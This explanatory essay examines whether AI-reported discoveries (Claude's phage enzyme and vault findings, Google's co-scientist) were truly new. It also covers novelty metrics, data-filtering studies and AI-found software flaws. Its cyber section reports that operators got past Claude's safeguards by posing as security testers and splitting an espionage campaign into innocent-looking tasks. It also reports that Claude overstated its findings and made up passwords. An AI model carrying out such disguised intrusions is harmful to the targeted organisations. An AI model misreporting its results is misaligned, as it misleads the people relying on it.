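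*An AI Went Looking Through DNA and Found Something Humans Had Missed* (Manney, 2026) quotes Anthropic as writing that earlier studies had identified the enzyme and that Claude "appears to be the first" to notice the array and the partner protein. The timeline below combines the published record with the account of Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist who recently completed his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen.

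| Date | Who knew or did what |
|---|---|
| September 2021 | Abby Korn, Jason Gill and two co-authors published the genome of the phage MarsHill. They described the enzyme and a non-coding region beside it, but not the repeats or the partner gene. |
| 2022 | Another group published the SA1 data without studying this system. Mestre says he first found the enzymes that year. |
| 2023 | A paper on the phage DC4 reported a reverse transcriptase in every giant staphylococcal phage it covered. |
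| Before autumn 2025 | Mestre says his group found the associated RNAs, using the same SA1 data. |
| About 2023 to 2026 | Mestre worked regularly with Claude and uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of manuscripts on the enzymes. |
| Spring 2026 | Anthropic formed its biology group. |
| September 23, 2026 | Anthropic announced ART. |
| September 27, 2026 | The New York Times reported Mestre's objection. |

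Details of the published papers come from Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026) and Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito*. Mestre's dates come from the New York Times report, as relayed in The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*.

Mestre calls the two results "essentially the same finding". He says he cannot show that Anthropic took his work, and he does not accuse the company of doing so deliberately. He suggests that information about his research may have reached the model through training, or that the search may have involved more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. He told CNN that he considered the second explanation more plausible.

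Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that Claude had not trained on users' conversations, and that its molecular biologists had no access to those conversations. Mestre's work was unpublished, so the first point does not rebut his claim. The other two would rule out the most direct ways the discovery could have come from his account, but outsiders cannot check them.

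Anthropic's tests give some reason to think Claude could have noticed the repeats without knowing Mestre's work. The company asked seven of its models to describe the system from the same DNA. When the DNA was in the prompt, the four most capable models noticed the repeats in at least 90% of attempts. When the DNA was in files and the models had analysis tools, the rate for one model fell to 32%. In 39% of the attempts with files, according to Infobae, the model never read a long enough stretch to see more than one repeat. A model that remembered the system could have mentioned the repeats without reading them, so the drop suggests that the models relied on the DNA they read. Yoon and colleagues also link the observation to signals inside Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA.

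These tests begin after someone has chosen the right stretch of DNA. In the original search, an agent made that choice, and the model's training data could have influenced it. The shared use of the SA1 data is another specific overlap, although anyone looking for RNA measurements from a phage with this enzyme might well have chosen the same experiment.

Another discovery that week makes an independent finding more plausible. A team that included Stanford researchers posted a preprint on similar arrays beside a different family of enzymes. They had found the arrays with a model that was trained only on DNA and so could not have learned about them from anyone's dissertation.

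Mestre's second explanation is the expertise of the people around the agents. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, notes that the preprint's lead author, Peter Yoon, used to work in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. By his count, four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. Such a team would know what kind of brief was likely to succeed and which of 19 reports were worth testing in the laboratory. That could explain part of the success without any leak.

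Even if Claude found ART independently, a human may have described it first. If Mestre's drafts described the arrays before Claude reported them, the discovery would have been new only to Claude. Dated copies of the drafts could settle this without access to Anthropic's records.

### A second overlap

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped find vaults in bacteria and phages. Vaults are hollow protein particles that biologists discovered in rat cells in 1986, and nobody knows what they do. Claude searched a database of 15 billion proteins and found relatives of the main vault protein in 29 large groups of bacteria, in four groups of archaea (another kind of single-celled organism) and in phages. The company's scientists put the genes for 44 of these relatives into *E. coli*. They could purify protein from 15 of the genes, and seven of those proteins formed vault-like particles.

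Mestre objected again. According to *Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, he found the overlap suspicious because he had been developing a program, also with Claude's help, to model how similar proteins assemble into vaults in bacteria and phages. Anthropic denied that his work had influenced its analyses.

Two overlaps with the same researcher are harder to attribute to chance than one, but both concern proteins from phages and bacteria, which is Mestre's field, and Anthropic was searching public databases that other groups also use. The evolutionary biochemist Edward Marcotte was not surprised by the search results, because earlier studies had pointed to vault proteins in bacteria and phages. He saw the real advance in the experiments that showed the particles forming, according to Qubit's *Az Anthropic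 mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026). Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and had recently joined the project as an adviser, said it was hard to tell how much of the credit belonged to Claude and how much to the company's money.

### The hypothesis the London laboratory already had

Google's AI co-scientist is a group of agents, built on Gemini 2.0, that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. To test it, José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London gave it a question they had already answered in the laboratory. They study cf-PICIs, stretches of DNA that spread between bacteria in protein shells. cf-PICIs make their own shells but not the tails that attach to a bacterium and inject the DNA, so they take tails from phages.

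The team had found the same elements in several species of bacteria and wanted to know how they got there, since a phage tail usually fits only a narrow range of hosts. Its unpublished experiments showed that the shells can leave a cell without a tail and pick up tails from phages of different species. The co-scientist's top-ranked hypothesis was that the elements widen their host range by interacting with the tails of many phages. Penadés told the BBC that he wrote to Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, and that the company said no.

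| Date | Who knew or did what |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Penadés's team published the finding that cf-PICIs take tails from phages. The researchers thought at the time that the tails came only from phages in the same cell. |
| Between 2023 and early 2025 | The team found that the elements also pick up tails outside the cell. It did not publish this. |
| Early 2025 | The co-scientist received the question and returned the matching hypothesis in two days. |
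| February 2025 | Google announced the system, and the team made its laboratory results public. |
| March 2025 | New Scientist reported that the material given to the system had included the 2023 paper. |

The criticism in New Scientist is largely right. The team had supplied the essential part of the answer, the idea that these elements use phage tails. Penadés told the magazine that the pieces had already been published separately and that the system had put them together, which is recombination in the terms used here. The remaining step was to extend the mechanism to phages of other species. New Scientist suggested that the system may have succeeded because it overlooked the apparent limitation that had held the researchers back.

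That remaining step had taken the researchers time, so the result is not trivial. But comparing the system's two days with the team's several years is misleading because those years included the experiments that proved the idea, whereas the system only proposed it. The question also specified the feature to explain, which was the one the team had already explained.

### How a known idea can reach a model

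The two disputes involve four main ways that an idea people already had can enter a system's answer, and each leaves a different record.

| Route | Record that would settle it | Enzyme system | Phage tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | The training collection, or a comparison with a model trained without the relevant text | The 2021–2023 papers were public before the search. | The 2023 paper was public before the test. |
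| Search during the task | A log of every query and every page opened, with times | The agent searched the literature after it noticed the repeats. | The system could search the web. |
| Files and instructions | The complete prompt, with all attachments | The brief mentioned partner genes but not repeats. | The team supplied the 2023 paper. |
| Users' conversations | The account's data settings, the list of sources used in training, and records of staff access | Mestre uploaded drafts; Anthropic denies any use of them. | Penadés asked about access to his files; Google denied it. |

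The agent that noticed the repeats searched the literature afterwards, so that search cannot have given it the idea. But to trace the idea's origin, an investigator would also need the logs of the supervising agent, which had picked the region for some reason, and of any other session whose notes reached it.

Conversations are the hardest route to exclude. They could enter training as written, or as summaries and examples that another model produced from them, which a search for the original sentences would miss. Searching the training data for the phage's DNA would not help either, because the genomes are public. An auditor would do better to look for Mestre's private names for the system, or to give Claude's search task to a model whose training ended before he uploaded his drafts. If that model succeeded, it would show that Claude did not need the drafts.

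Knowledge can also enter a result through human direction rather than the model's training. A researcher who knows the answer may choose the database, reject unpromising attempts or ask one more question about the right gene. Checking for this requires the full history of messages and abandoned runs. Yoon and colleagues describe a search with no human input after the brief, so any such influence would have come through the wording of the brief, earlier trials or the selection of reports.

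### Why mathematics is easier to audit

Judging whether a proof is new can take longer than checking it, as Google's team found with the Erdős problems. But an open conjecture has an exact statement, so people can agree on whether an earlier paper proves it. A biological finding is less exactly defined. The enzyme, the neighbouring region and the RNA data were all public before Claude's search, and whether ART was already known depends on how much of the system someone must have described for it to count as known.

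The answer to a biological question is also easier to guess than a correct proof of several pages. The co-scientist returned five ranked hypotheses, each short enough to state in a sentence or two, and only one of them had to be roughly right to match the laboratory's conclusion.

A program can check a proof of an open conjecture, as in Epoch AI's test, but testing a biological hypothesis requires an experiment. Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, expects it to be a while before robots can do the fiddly, one-off work that a good student does almost by instinct. A tester who wants to score a hypothesis immediately therefore has to use a question that somebody has already answered, as Penadés did, and the answer may have leaked. An unanswered question may take months or years of laboratory work, during which other groups can reach the same result.

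An auditor could partly address this problem by writing artificial genomes, hiding unfamiliar arrangements of genes and repeats in some of them, and checking whether agents report them. Because the arrangements would be invented, no paper or conversation could contain the answers. The test would measure whether agents can notice an unfamiliar pattern, but it could not establish how Claude came to notice ART.

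## What models can do when the relevant text is removed from their training

Outsiders could not settle the dispute over Claude's enzyme system, partly because they did not know what was in the model's training text. Researchers who train their own models, or who use models with published training text, can search all of that text for passages that resemble an output. They can also remove a subject before training and test what the model can still do. If models only retrieve and recombine, a model trained without any description of a method should produce it only when the method's parts remain elsewhere in the training text.

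### Measuring distance from the training text

The simplest check for copying is to look for shared word sequences. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens, and a text counts as original to the extent that its n-grams don't appear in the training text. This catches verbatim copying but is a poor test of novelty. "Take the tablets with food" and "have something to eat when you swallow the pills" give the same advice without sharing two words in a row. A model that paraphrases its sources therefore looks original, and so does one that writes nonsense. Long passages almost always look original because few sequences of fifty words ever occur twice.

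Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, compare meanings instead. They define the novelty of a text y as

novelty(y) = the minimum, over all passages d in the training collection, of 1 − cos(φ(y), φ(d))

Here φ is an embedding, a function that turns a passage into a long list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine is close to 1 when two lists point in nearly the same direction. Novelty is therefore the distance to the one training passage closest in meaning. The researchers estimate it in three steps:

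1. A fast search finds the 100 training passages closest to the model's text. Each passage is up to 512 tokens long.
2. A slower and more precise program cuts the model's text into pieces of 50 to 500 tokens, compares each piece with those passages token by token, and keeps the highest similarity.
3. The researchers put human writing from outside the training collection through the same two steps and divide the model's scores by the median human score.

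After the third step, a score of 1 means that the model's text is as close to the training collection as new human writing is, and a higher score means that it is less novel. The step matters because raw similarity varies with length and subject, and people also repeat one another. Most studies of machine-learning agents lacked such a human baseline.

Davydov and colleagues applied the method to SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models with public training text, at 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. When the models continued a 1,000-token passage from a human document, SmolLM's text was about as close to the training collection as human writing was, and SmolLM2's was slightly closer. Without a passage to continue, both families stayed closer to the collection, although the distance generally grew as the text got longer. The models also drew on training text over much longer stretches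 than earlier n-gram studies had reported.

In tests with right and wrong answers, the researchers measured novelty only in the correct ones, so that errors would not count as novel. Solutions to school mathematics problems stayed close to the training text because there are few ways to write a correct one. Answers to questions about common misconceptions were further from the training text. Instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests, made SmolLM2's answers more novel.

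An example from Davydov and colleagues shows how hard it is to separate novelty from error. Asked what happens if you swallow gum, the basic 1.7-billion-parameter model answered that it is not harmful. This answer scored 4.88, meaning it was far closer to the training text than the human reference answer was. The instruction-tuned version warned of a blocked digestive system and scored 0.51. The researchers count both answers as correct, but the reference answer is that gum passes through the digestive system, and the warning, which is the more novel answer, fits that less well.

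The larger SmolLM2 models stayed closer to the training text than the smaller ones, which Davydov and colleagues link to a tendency of larger models to memorise more. This comparison is shaky for mathematics because the smaller basic model got 40 problems right and the larger one 394, so their scores come from largely different questions.

Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output*, keep n-grams but give no credit for originality without quality. If o is the fraction of n-grams that never occur in the training text and q is a quality score for the task, then

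novelty = 2 × o × q / (o + q)

The score is the harmonic mean of originality and quality, which stays low if either is low. A text with originality 0.9 and quality 0.1 scores only 0.18, while a text with 0.5 on both scores 0.5. Padmakumar and colleagues tested three families of models with open training data on story completion, poetry and creative uses of tools. In the 2025 version, they drew 250 prompts for each task and had a language model grade the quality.

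Some basic models wrote less novel text than people on the internet do. Novelty rose as the OLMo models grew from 1 to 7 to 32 billion parameters. Padmakumar and colleagues attribute the rise to better quality, which their measure rewards directly. The rise therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the SmolLM result, since a larger model can write better and still keep closer to its sources. Changing the prompt had a much smaller effect, and often raised originality but lowered quality.

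Neither measure can distinguish a recombination from a new component. Davydov and colleagues compare a text with the single closest passage, so a text that joins ideas from two distant documents counts as novel even if both ideas are old. They also warn that their scores describe how a model writes in general and cannot show where a particular output came from. A similar passage in the training text may have played no part in the answer. To find out whether a model needs a passage, researchers have to train a model without it.

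### Taking hazardous biology out of pretraining

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models on data from which they had removed biology text that could help someone develop a biological weapon. They wanted a safeguard for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and retrain. Their experiment also tests how well a model can handle a subject without training text on it.

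The researchers first had a language model compile a list of technical terms from 24,453 relevant papers, then flagged any training document that contained at least two of them. In the strictest version, they removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training collection. In a milder version, a second program checked the flagged documents in the last stage of training and kept those it classified as harmless. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering.

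O'Brien and colleagues measured what the models had lost with a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological threats. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gave 46% correct, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a version that never shows the model the options together and instead compares the probability it assigns to each answer. On that version, the models trained on filtered text scored no better than chance. These models showed no loss of general knowledge or everyday reasoning.

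The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge. They also compared filtering with circuit breaking, which retrains a finished model so that hazardous prompts disrupt its internal processing.

| Attempt to bring the knowledge back | Filtered before training | Circuit breaking after training |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on unrelated encyclopaedia text | No change | Protection soon fails |
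| Further training on the hazardous biology, up to 10,000 steps | Still resists | Protection fails more than ten times sooner |
| A passage containing the answer placed in the prompt | Model answers well | Model still struggles |
| Hazardous training and a passage in the prompt together | Protection fails | Protection fails |

The first row is the most informative about what a model stores. If training on unrelated text brings an ability back, the safeguard had only hidden it. The filtered models had no hidden ability to bring back. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of research on models' internal workings, also distinguishes suppressing a behaviour from removing the knowledge beneath it.

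In the second row, the filtered models were trained on about 305 million tokens of the removed subject over roughly 17 hours. This was equal to about 0.06% of their original training text, which may partly explain why they learned so little. A short passage in the prompt helped far more. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, which someone without training could answer easily with the summary but not without it. The filtered models did well when given the summary, so they could still read a biology paper and draw a conclusion from it, even though they lacked the removed facts.

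Filtering training data has less effect on an agent that can search the web, because the agent can look up what its model never learned and filtering does not impair its ability to use what it finds. O'Brien and colleagues add that such an agent gives a person limited extra help, because the person could run the same search.

O'Brien and colleagues also rewrote the hazardous biology papers with errors and mixed them into the training text, expecting this to protect the models further. Instead, it often raised the models' scores on the test. The researchers suspect that the corrupted papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to help them guess.

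### Filtering single words

The main follow-up removes words instead of documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, point out that a useful document often contains a few sentences on an unwanted subject, and that a model can learn from fragments. In 2019, for example, GPT-2 learned some basic French from English documents that occasionally contained a little French, such as a quoted saying.

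Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, from language models while keeping knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They used a small program to mark the medical tokens in the training text, then either hid those tokens from the model or let it read them without learning to predict them. The largest model that never saw the medical tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. Models trained with token filtering scored around chance on medical entrance exams, and their free answers to patients' questions were correct about a tenth as often as those of unfiltered models. Their scores on biology questions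 did not noticeably fall.

In this experiment, larger filtered models did better on medical text than smaller ones, but they improved more slowly than unfiltered models, so the gap widened as models grew. The biology left in their training data was therefore not enough for them to reconstruct medicine, at least at this size. These models are tiny by current standards, though, and a medical exam tests many facts that nobody could work out from biology alone, such as which of two drugs did better in a trial.

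The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours, and adds that researchers do not yet fully understand how training data gives rise to abilities. One plausible reason for the difference is that removing a whole domain also removes most of the material from which a model could reconstruct any one piece of it, while removing a narrow behaviour leaves the related material in place.

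### Inference from scattered hints

Training text can still imply a fact when no document states it. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues tested whether a model can recover such a fact. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on thousands of small observations, each of which revealed almost nothing alone, then asked it about the underlying fact, using questions it had not been trained on.

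| Hidden fact | One of the training examples | Question afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| City 50337 is Paris | City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney | What country is City 50337 in? |
| Coin A lands heads 70% of the time | One toss of Coin A gave tails | How likely is heads? |
| f divides by 3 and rounds down | f(19) = 6 | What does f compute? |
| X1 is 1; X2 and X3 are 0 | X1 + X2 + X3 is odd | What is X2? |

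In the first task, the distance to Sydney places the unknown city somewhere on a circle around Sydney. The distance to a second known city gives another circle, which crosses the first at two points. A third distance determines which point is correct. To use these distances, a model needs to know roughly where the known cities lie, which it learned in pretraining. The researchers gave the unknown city the made-up label "City 50337" and used only known cities at least 2,000 km from it. They also added random errors to the distances so that the model could not match them with figures it had memorised.

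Researchers trained ten copies of GPT-3.5 on 5,045 statements for each of five hidden cities. The models predicted distances to faraway cities with an average error of 283 km. They also answered questions about the country, the city's name and the local food better than a baseline that mixed up the hidden cities. No training document mentioned France or food in connection with City 50337.

Putting up to 200 of the observations in the prompt worked much worse than training on them, and essentially failed for the cities and the coins. The researchers did not let the model reason step by step, which would probably have helped. Still, the comparison suggests the inference happened during training, through many small adjustments to the parameters. If so, a log of the model's later work would not show where the fact came from. The fact would also be harder to trace than one remembered from a document,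 because it has no single source.

The ability was unreliable. GPT-3.5 never learned some of the functions, though GPT-4 did better on all four tasks used to compare them. Treutlein and colleagues left open whether models could infer more complicated facts this way. The setting also made inference easier, because the training data contained thousands of statements about a single hidden fact, all in the same form. Real hints about a censored subject would be sparser and mixed with unrelated text.

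Every hidden answer was also something the model could already express, such as Paris or division. The model had to infer which of these familiar things an unfamiliar name referred to. Even so, filtering out every explicit statement of a fact can fail if the fact follows from the statements that remain.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes work in which fine-tuned models could state the behaviour they had learned from their training examples, although no example described it. Other models learned to rely more on trustworthy sources when later training examples agreed with those sources. The paper explains the second result as abduction, since a source's reliability would account for the examples. Zahavy says language models cannot perform this kind of inference, but he asks for a premise that nobody has proposed, whereas these models select among explanations that the training text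 already makes available.

### Models that stop at an early year

Developers can train a model only on text written before a chosen year and test whether it arrives at something people discovered afterwards. Filtering by date removes every later idea without anyone having to list them. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), a review of models trained this way, notes that telling a modern model to forget later knowledge does not reliably remove it, especially when the question and the later event are connected only causally.

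In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained one of the largest models of this kind, the 13-billion-parameter talkie, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They ask whether such a model could arrive at the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or the theoretical computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked the harder question of whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity.

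Their experiment was more modest. They gave models trained on pre-1931 text a few example programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and asked them to write new ones. Each model had 100 attempts per problem. The models solved far fewer problems than models trained on the web, though the number rose slowly with model size. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the best case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

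Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that the model understands inverse functions. People were decoding messages by shifting letters back long before 1931, so the model had the concept from its training text and the notation from the prompt. The result is a recombination, but no one could have combined these parts in this form before the language existed. A model that only repeated strings from its training text could not have produced it.

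Later knowledge leaks into models with an early cutoff, and this matters more as their results become more impressive. Levine and colleagues describe several leaks in their own post, although they call such models free of contamination by construction. Old books come with modern introductions and footnotes, some documents carry the wrong date, and modern text-recognition programs sometimes insert present-day facts when they transcribe old pages. Levine and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model, talkie, learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. During fine-tuning, they also had one of Anthropic's Claude models grade talkie's answers, then trained talkie on its own conversations with another Claude model. An earlier, smaller version wrote in the style of list articles after the graded training.

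Researchers check for leaks by measuring a model's surprise (how unlikely it rates a text) at accounts of events from different years. Talkie's surprise at short descriptions of historical events rises after its cutoff, most clearly for the 1950s and 1960s. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) combines this measure with direct questions about 2,344 events, where a correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests a leak. A rise in surprise is not conclusive evidence of a clean cutoff, because it can also come from changes in the text itself. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) tested a model of classical Chinese with an 1840 cutoff on histories that later scholars compiled year by year. Among models of older text, surprise rose for later years whether or not the training text stopped in 1840, even in one model whose training collection included the test history.

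*GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, a model card on Hugging Face, describes a similar experiment in physics, using a model trained on 22 billion tokens from before 1900 and then on physics texts. Its developer used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards answers that score well, to make it reason about why nineteenth-century physics could not explain the photoelectric effect, the radiation of hot bodies and radioactive decay. The card reports a score of 0.58 without explaining the scale. Whoever chose these three phenomena knew that each would overturn the old physics, so the choice gave the model a large part of the discovery, much as the London laboratory's question gave Google's system the feature to explain.

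### Facts, methods and the parts that remain

The results fit the sceptical prediction best where the missing item is a fact that someone had to observe. A model cannot work out from general biology how a particular experiment turned out, so the filtered models could not recover what the filter removed. The prediction fails where the rest of the text implies the missing item. The distances implied that City 50337 was Paris, and anyone who understands an encoder and subtraction can write the decoder. Whether removal works therefore depends less on whether the model has read the item than on whether it can derive the item from what it has read and been given.

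Methods usually fall between these cases. The walk that settled problem 1196 could be derived from standard number theory, so a model could produce it without having read about it. Because nobody had written the walk down, the problem served as a kind of removal experiment. Epoch AI's test on open conjectures works the same way, but it withholds only the solution and leaves all its components in the training data.

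A stricter test would remove a component from a capable agent's training and check whether the agent reinvents it. The models in these experiments were too weak for such a test. The filtered models had at most 6.9 billion parameters and talkie has 13 billion, and none of them could have produced the proofs or designs in dispute, even with the relevant text. A failure by models this small is weak evidence about what stronger ones can rebuild. Text has to be filtered before pretraining, so repeating the experiment at the scale of GPT-6 Astra would require training a second model of that size.

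Choosing which component to remove would also be difficult. O'Brien and colleagues could find text on hazardous biology by its vocabulary, because papers on the subject use words that are rare elsewhere. A proof technique such as counting the same thing in two ways has no distinctive vocabulary. It appears in textbooks, puzzle columns and shopkeepers' accounts, often without a name, and a filter that removed every instance might also remove so much mathematics that the model could not learn the rest.

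## Cyberattacks with ordinary tools and newly found flaws

Nobody has a full catalogue of proof techniques, but security researchers keep public lists of the ways software fails. Agents have helped attackers break into organisations with freely available tools, and have found thousands of flaws that the software's makers had missed. The lists help show how much of this was new.

### Known tools, new flaws and new classes

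A vulnerability is a weakness in software that lets someone do what the software should prevent, such as reading another user's files. An exploit is a program or an input that takes advantage of it. Researchers group vulnerabilities into classes by the mistake behind them. For example, in a buffer overflow, a program copies incoming data into a space that is too small, and the excess overwrites neighbouring memory. One public catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), lists the classes, and another gives each flaw a number. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, files a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system under CWE-121, the entry for buffer overflows in the part of memory that holds temporary data (*CVE-2026-4747*, 2026).

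Security researchers call a flaw a zero-day if the software's makers don't know about it. Anthropic defines the term this way, but its researchers have also used it for flaws that nobody knew about. The difference matters because a criminal group or an intelligence agency may find a flaw and keep it secret for years, so nobody can be sure that a zero-day is new to humanity.

An attack can therefore contain three degrees of novelty:

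- Known tool: the agent uses published software, or a flaw already on record, in the documented way.
- New flaw: the agent finds an unrecorded flaw that belongs to a recorded class.
- New class: the agent finds a kind of flaw, or a technique of attack, that nobody had described.

Finding a new flaw resembles the discovery of the enzyme system in phages, which may have been new but was noticed by an old method. Only a new class of flaw would be a new component in the sense used here, and people rarely find one. One example is Spectre, disclosed in 2018, in which processors leak secrets through work they do in advance and then discard. Even Spectre relied on an older way of reading secrets from small differences in timing.

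### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group that was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and says the Chinese state sponsored it (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

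The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their software split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate, and passed these to several instances of Claude.

| Stage | What Claude did | What the operators did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Entered the targets |
| Exploring the targets' systems | Almost everything | Approved the move from exploring to attacking |
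| Breaking in | Found weaknesses, wrote and tested attack code | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack |
| Moving through a network | Collected passwords and certificates and tried them on other systems | Authorised their use |
| Taking data | Searched, sorted and summarised it | Approved what to take |

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, based on the speed and volume of requests and the pattern of activity. In its example of a break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. But people chose the targets and decided at each critical point whether to go further, so the goals of the campaign came from them.

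Anthropic reports that the group relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source software for testing security, such as network scanners and password crackers, and used hardly any malware of its own. The group's own development work connected these tools to Claude, which Anthropic describes as "integration rather than novel capabilities". The operation was new in its speed and in how little people had to do. At its peak it made several requests per second, which no human team could match.

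Most of the campaign therefore counts as use of known tools. Some of it may go further, because Claude also found weaknesses in the targets' systems and wrote code to exploit them. The one weakness Anthropic identifies is a familiar type, in which an attacker tricks a server into making requests for them. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone had already recorded that flaw.

The evidence comes from Anthropic alone. The company does not name the victims, explain how it traced the group to China, or list technical traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that other defenders could search for in their own records. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained that Anthropic had published figures on a later project while withholding the details and expecting people to trust it, and the same complaint applies here.

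Some of Anthropic's disclosures weaken its headline claim. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have passwords that did not work, and it presented public information as a critical discovery. The operators had to check its results, and Anthropic could see only how they used Claude. If they did much of that checking outside Claude, the human share of the work was larger than Anthropic estimated.

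### What Claude Mythos Preview found

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5, the model that searched for enzymes, but did not release it to the public. Under Project Glasswing, about 50 partners used it to look for flaws in their own software, while Anthropic searched open-source software.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe the search in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. Claude first rated each file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. Separate agents then each took one file, starting with the highest-rated, and were told little more than to find a vulnerability. Each agent read the code, guessed what might go wrong and ran the program to test the guess. A final agent judged whether each reported flaw was real and worth attention. The agents had no internet access,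 so they could not look up flaws during the search.

Anthropic has described a few of the finds, all of which now have fixes:

| Software | Age of the flaw | Class | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security | 27 years | Integer overflow, where a number grows too large for its type | An attacker can crash the machine |
| FreeBSD | 17 years | Buffer overflow | An attacker can take control |
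| FFmpeg, which processes video | 16 years | Writing outside the allotted memory | A crash; control is unlikely |

People had examined all three programs closely. Testers had long tried to break FFmpeg by fuzzing, which means feeding a program millions of randomly generated inputs and watching for crashes. Carlini and colleagues say the FFmpeg flaw's survival points to a qualitative difference between language models and earlier methods. That difference is in how the model searches, but the flaw it found, a mismatch between two sizes of number, is a textbook mistake.

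In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave totals. The partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity, and Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Anthropic gave more detail on its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Mythos Preview reported | 23,019 |
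| Those it rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| High or critical reports that people had assessed | 1,752 |
| Assessed reports that described a real flaw | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| Assessed reports that people also rated high or critical | 1,094 (62.4%) |

The headline figure of 23,019 is therefore the number of flaws the model reported, whether or not they were confirmed. Memory errors, which made up most of the flaws Carlini and colleagues described, can be confirmed almost automatically because a standard tool detects when a program touches memory it should not. Anthropic relied mostly on outside security firms to confirm other flaws and to judge the severity of all the flaws. In April, reviewers had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. The later, larger sample looks less favourable, though the two samples may differ in what they included.

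Confirmation by a software's maintainers is stronger evidence, and it has come slowly. When Anthropic published its May figures, it had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers and knew of patches for 75. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded 1,596 reported flaws of all severities and 97 patches at that time. By November 2, Anthropic's dashboard (2026) showed 5,087 reported flaws in 680 projects and 629 patches, so the share with a known patch had risen from about 6% to 12%.

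Schneier found the low number of patches suspicious. Anthropic says the number is low because maintainers usually have 90 days to respond, some patches appear without an announcement, and volunteers cannot keep up. These reasons are plausible, and some maintainers asked the company to report flaws more slowly. A missing patch also does not show that a flaw was imaginary. In the FreeBSD case, the maker has publicly confirmed the flaw. The developer who wrote the fix, markj (2026), credits Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic with the report in *rpcsec_gss*.

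### Whether the model could have remembered them

Carlini and colleagues chose zero-days partly to settle the question of provenance, much as Epoch AI chose unsolved conjectures.

Testing a model on newly found flaws rules out memory only if nobody had already described them, which is not always the case. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, found several cases in Anthropic's public list where the patch seems to be older than the report, so the maintainers may have found those flaws themselves. In another case, a company called AISLE had found a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. These cases look like exceptions, though. For example, a flaw that went unfixed in OpenBSD for 27 years probably had no public description.

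Buffer overflows are a well-known class of flaw, and training text contains many accounts of them, along with the code that caused them and the code that fixed them. Clive Robinson, a regular commenter on Schneier's blog, makes the sceptic's argument that models find flaws that resemble those in their training text, and that the randomness in their output adds "a little fuzzing", which turns up unrecorded examples of known classes. Everything that Anthropic has described in detail is consistent with this. But Robinson also thinks the flaws found this way are mostly inconsequential, whereas the FreeBSD flaw was serious because it let an attacker take over a server.

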